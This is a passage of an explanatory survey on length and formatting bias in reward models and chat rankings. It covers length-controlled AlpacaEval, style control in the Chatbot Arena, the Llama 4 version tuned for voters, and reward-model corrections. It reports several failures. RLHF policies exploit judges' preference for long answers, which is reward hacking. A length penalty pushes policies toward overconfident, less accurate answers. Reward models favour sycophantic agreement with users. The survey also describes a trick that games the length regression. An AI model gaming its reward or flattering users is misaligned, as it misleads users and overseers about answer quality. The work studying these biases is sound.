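The more common approach subtracts a length penalty from the reward, so a poor answer gains as much from being short as an excellent one. In the researchers' experiments, policies trained this way quickly shortened their answers and got worse at the task, however strong the penalty was. Singhal and colleagues also added their length penalty to the reward as a separate term, and it failed.

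Multiplying gives only partial protection, because the training algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the group's spread. If every answer in a group is equally poor, the rewards differ only because of length, and this step magnifies those differences. Multiplying helps most when the answers in a group differ in quality.

The next table shows scores on two automatic chat benchmarks, with the average answer length in tokens.

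| Model and training | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B, standard reward | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B, rescaled reward | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B, standard reward | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B, rescaled reward | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |

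With the rescaled reward, the larger model improved on both benchmarks and its answers stayed almost exactly the same length. The smaller model's answers grew by about a fifth or less, whereas under the standard reward they became nearly three times as long and its AlpacaEval score fell.

Most of the gain from training clearly did not require longer answers. Language models rather than people scored the answers, but a judge with a simple bias toward length would have favored the standard policies. The rescaled reward's small lead over the standard one is less certain because it could reflect variation between training runs.

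During training with the rescaled reward, answers first grew longer and then shorter again while the reward held up. The researchers interpret this as the policy first learning to write better answers and then removing unnecessary text.

### When longer reasoning is useful

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and training often makes this reasoning longer. The reward may come from a program that checks the final answer, so no one's preference for length affects it. In that case, extra tokens increase the expected reward only if they make a correct answer more likely.

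MiniMax released one version of M1 that could write up to 40,000 tokens and another that could write up to 80,000. The second version scored higher on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high school contest (86.0% against 83.3%), and on a set of logic puzzles (86.8% against 80.1%). Both versions scored 44.7% on a test of general conversation. The longer limit was not the only difference, because the second version also had further training on harder problems.

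Limiting how long a model reasons can make it much less accurate. In one comparison from the 2026 study, a model with standard training solved 41.0% of AIME problems using an average of 12,885 tokens, while a version trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens solved 32.5%. On MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems, the version with the limit used a quarter as many tokens, and accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 86.5%.

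However, a reward for correct answers does not ensure that every token is useful. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the standard way, its average response on MATH500 grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, but its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. With the rescaled reward, accuracy rose to 94.0% and the average fell to 1,764 tokens. On the harder AIME problems, the model trained with the rescaled reward used 7,923 tokens, over four times as many as on MATH500, and solved 60.1%, compared with 57.1% after standard training.

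MiniMax also saw unproductive growth in the length of its reasoning model's responses. As MiniMax raised the token limit, unsuccessful attempts grew longer much faster than successful ones, and the ends of some responses became garbled. Some responses also became repetitive, so MiniMax stopped any response in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 99%.

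## Adjusting chat rankings and reward models for length and formatting

Public rankings of chat models have to compare answers of very different lengths. In 2024, two rankings adjusted for this much as Stiennon and colleagues had in 2020, by using a regression to estimate how often one system would win if both systems' answers were equally long. AlpacaEval applied the method to a language model's judgments, and Chatbot Arena to votes from the public. Researchers have also tried to remove the preference for length from reward models, which is riskier because policies then train on the corrected reward.

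The three regressions have the same basic form. In each, $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the strengths of the two systems, and the $b$ terms measure how much length or formatting affects the result.

| Regression | Predicted probability that A beats B | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | $\sigma\big(a_A - a_B + b \log \frac{\text{len}_A}{\text{len}_B}\big)$ | Paid labelers |
| AlpacaEval, 2024 | $\sigma\big(a_A - a_B + b_A \tanh\frac{\text{len}_A - \text{len}_B}{s} + (c_A - c_B)\,d_x\big)$ | Language model |
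| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | $\sigma\big(a_A - a_B + \sum_k b_k z_k\big)$ | Public voters |

The 2020 regression compared a few summarizers built by one team. AlpacaEval had results for more than 120 models from many developers, and the Arena adjusted for formatting as well as length. Developers want to rank well, so they have a reason to adapt their models to whatever raises their scores.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

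AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer all of them. A judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's designers did not adjust for length at first, because people in their data had shown a bias toward longer answers similar to the judge's.

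*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that a single sentence in the prompt could greatly change a model's win rate. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of the time against its own ordinary answers when told to answer with as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

Their regression has three parts:

- **Model.** The difference $a_A - a_B$ describes how good the tested model is compared with the baseline.
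- **Length.** The difference in length, divided by its standard deviation $s$, goes through the tanh function, which levels off at 1 and −1. Extra length therefore matters less and less once the gap is large. Each model has its own coefficient $b_A$.
- **Instruction.** The number $d_x$ describes how hard instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $c_A - c_B$ describes how much that affects the comparison. This part makes the other estimates more precise.

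To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the difference in length to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predictions over all instructions. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a 30% win rate into 70%.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's. Adjusting for length raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. Its odds of winning rose from 0.19 to 0.43, so by the regression's estimate, writing short answers had more than halved them. One open model, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, saw its win rate fall from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. The largest losses were among open models trained with RLHF, which would make sense if their developers had been exploiting the judge's preference for length.

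The adjustment also made the prompting trick much less effective. GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 still ranged from 21.6% to 33.8%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, since a model prompted to be concise can leave out useful information.

Dubois and colleagues then compared AlpacaEval's ranking with the Chatbot Arena's. Adjusting AlpacaEval for length raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, although the p-value was 0.07, so the improvement could be due to chance. The Arena did not yet adjust for length, so its ranking still included any preference its voters had for long answers. If AlpacaEval's judge had favored length exactly as much as the voters did, removing the judge's preference should have reduced the agreement. The increase suggests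 that the judge favored length more than the voters did.

A regression of this kind also creates new ways to cheat. A developer can cut every answer to a few characters, except those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model then loses only when its answers are short, so the regression attributes the losses to length. With this trick, a GPT-4 model scored 3.7% without length control and 25.9% with it. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of $b_A$, which reduced the length-controlled score to 12.2%, still more than three times the score without length control.

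Researchers were still using the length-controlled win rate in 2026, including to test corrections to reward models.

### Style control in the Chatbot Arena

In the Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. A logistic regression called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into a score for each model. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the Arena, added four features to this regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) lists them as the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. (Chat models produce this formatting with Markdown, a simple set of text symbols.)

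Each feature compares the two answers in proportion to their total:

$$z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

$f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two answers' values for feature $k$, such as length. Before normalization, answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 20/60, or 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give only 0.02. The Arena's fraction equals the tanh of half the 2020 log ratio. The two therefore behave almost identically for answers of similar length, but the Arena's version cannot exceed 1. AlpacaEval uses the absolute difference, so 20 extra tokens count equally in both examples.

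LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If each feature is normalized to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer would beat it 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win only 51% of the time. Lists look more important when the regression leaves out length, probably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

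Adjusting for both length and formatting lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Length has by far the largest coefficient, yet adjusting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone raised it to 8th. The coefficients describe an average comparison between models, whereas a model's change in rank depends on how unusual its style is and how close its rivals' scores are. When the regression leaves out length, the formatting coefficients also include some of length's effect.

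LMSYS acknowledged that these results are observational. In 2024 it planned randomized trials to measure the effects of length and formatting directly, which would be better evidence than a regression on existing votes.

### The Arena's ranking in 2026

Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and then, in early 2026, Arena. Its text ranking now adjusts for style by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment.

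The effect of style on votes varies with the kind of request. In August 2025, Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for models that search the web, after noticing that voters responded differently to style when judging those models (*Leaderboard Changelog*). For ordinary text conversations, LMArena (2025) found that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025.

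Arena has since used the same regression to correct for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from some one-model conversations that the site turns into comparisons of two models. These voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

### The Llama 4 version tuned for voters

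A regression can adjust only for the features it includes. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental appeared in the Arena's ranking. Meta's launch announcement called it an "experimental chat version". It differed from the version that Meta released for download.

After users raised questions, the Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and promised to test the downloadable version as well. Meta had disclosed that the version already tested was experimental, but the Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also said Meta had not interpreted the Arena's policy as it expected developers to, and it changed its policies as a result.

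*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended style control to emoji and emotional tone. With this adjustment, the experimental Llama model and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. This suggests that a cheerful tone had helped the Llama model, although Chen and colleagues note that positive answers may also be better in other ways.

A developer can also adapt to voters without special training, by testing many versions and publishing the one that scores best. This works like best-of-N sampling with voters in place of a reward model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions before the Llama 4 release and argues that such undisclosed testing distorts the ranking. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of the paper's figures, including its estimate that open models made up 8.8% of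 the leaderboard, which LMArena put at 40.9%.

Arena's *FAQ* confirms that developers test unreleased versions under code names and that only a version chosen for release receives a public rank. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release. Votes cast after release help because the highest score among many versions is partly luck, but they do not remove an advantage that comes from a style voters like.

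### Removing length from a reward model

Developers would have to correct the reward used in training to change how models write, not just how they rank. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested what they call mechanistic reward shaping, a way to correct the reward without retraining the reward model.

Before scoring an answer, a reward model turns it into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The method looks for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to length and removes it:

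1. The researchers take correct answers to grade-school math problems and have a language model write longer versions of them. In their data, the originals averaged 171 words and the longer versions 477.
2. They average the hidden states for each group and subtract one average from the other. After scaling to length 1, the result is a direction $p$ that separates long answers from short ones.
3. When the reward model scores a new answer with hidden state $h$, they subtract the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

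$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting α to 1 removes the whole component along $p$. For example, if $h$ is (2, 1) and $p$ is (0.6, 0.8), then $p \cdot h$ is 2 and the new hidden state is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $p$.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa. They checked how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, using both the short and the long correct answers. A model that judged only correctness would do equally well with both.

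The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer far more often when it was long than when it was short. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to eliminate the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in both kinds of model.

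The correction only slightly reduced accuracy elsewhere. On RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues showed statistically that the loss was less than 5 percentage points, but that is a lenient standard, since the top five models on the test's leaderboard are only about 5 points apart.

They also used the corrected models to choose the best of 64 answers, which is closer to how a reward model affects a policy. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five models. On math problems, accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The researchers built a new length direction for the AlpacaEval test from other AlpacaEval prompts, so these results do not show that the direction found with math problems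 works equally well for general requests.

The same method reduced a bias against uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers had lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The method failed for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise judge correctly, the five models preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right.

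### When one correction creates another bias

Two months later, some of the same researchers found that a successful length correction could make a policy worse in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the Skywork reward models. They subtracted a penalty for length from the reward:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

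With λ at 8, the strongest setting, each 100 tokens cost 8 points of reward. They trained four policies at each setting.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

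Responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

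Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping them. This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, which may have come partly from having fewer tokens to work out an answer.

A simplified calculation shows how removing one bias can strengthen another. Suppose the reward is $g_1$ times an answer's length plus $g_2$ times its confidence, and both features follow a normal distribution in the starting policy's answers. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy raises average confidence by

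$$\frac{C g_1 + V g_2}{\beta}$$

where $V$ is the variance of confidence and $C$ is its covariance with length. If longer answers tend to be less confident, $C$ is negative, so rewarding length was holding confidence down. With $C$ at −0.3, $g_1$ at 1 and β at 0.5, removing the length reward raises average confidence by 0.6. If $C$ were 0.3 instead, the same correction would lower confidence by 0.6.

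A correction's effect depends on the starting policy's own answers, but developers usually test reward models on a fixed set of answers from other sources. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated only from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or does harm, even if the test includes a perfect measure of quality. They hold the reward model, correction and test set fixed, and show that changing the starting policy can produce each of these outcomes. They also prove that developers can tell the outcomes apart by training policies with and without the correction, then comparing their answers on quality and every other feature that might have changed.

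Some published corrections fail this kind of test. One method from 2025 fits a curve to the relationship between reward and length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled AlpacaEval answers to all prompts. But best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer models ended up favoring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. One model's accuracy on math problems fell by 3.6 points. The mechanistic method did better, but it still reduced quality for one of the five models.

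Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published studies of such corrections. None reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared rather than shifted to another feature. In five studies, quality fell in at least one setting. Policies improved in another 12, but those studies did not measure enough other features to rule out such a shift. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on policies' quality.

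Sycophancy could be another substitute for length. The researchers analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to people who described conflicts in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so rewarding brevity might also reward sycophancy. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the length-penalty experiment.

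### Users who want length and structure

People may have good reasons to prefer long, formatted answers. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and LMSYS points out that writing out the steps of a solution may make an answer both longer and better. Adjusting for length would then give the better answer too little credit, as it might have done for the 2020 summaries. Such a correction could do lasting harm to a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues note that weakening a correction can help if it is merely too strong, but generally does not solve the problem if the correction removes a feature that carries real information about quality.

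An adjusted ranking score does not have to replace the original, so someone who likes headings and detail can still use the Arena's unadjusted ranking. Users can also ask for a longer answer. Dubois and colleagues raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 14 points with a one-sentence request of this kind. An unadjusted ranking therefore partly measures default settings that users can easily change.

This reply is more convincing for model judges than for human voters. AlpacaEval's ranking moved closer to people's choices after the adjustment, which is some evidence that the adjustment removed a fault in the judge. The Arena has no similar outside standard to decide how much of its voters' preference for length is a mistake.

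Fein and colleagues try to stop extra words from leading a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. They do not try to make the score independent of length. For one Skywork model that had penalized long answers, their correction raised the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.267 to 0.305. Their standard is reasonable for math problems, where a program can check the answer, but it is much harder to apply to open-ended requests, such as writing a story.
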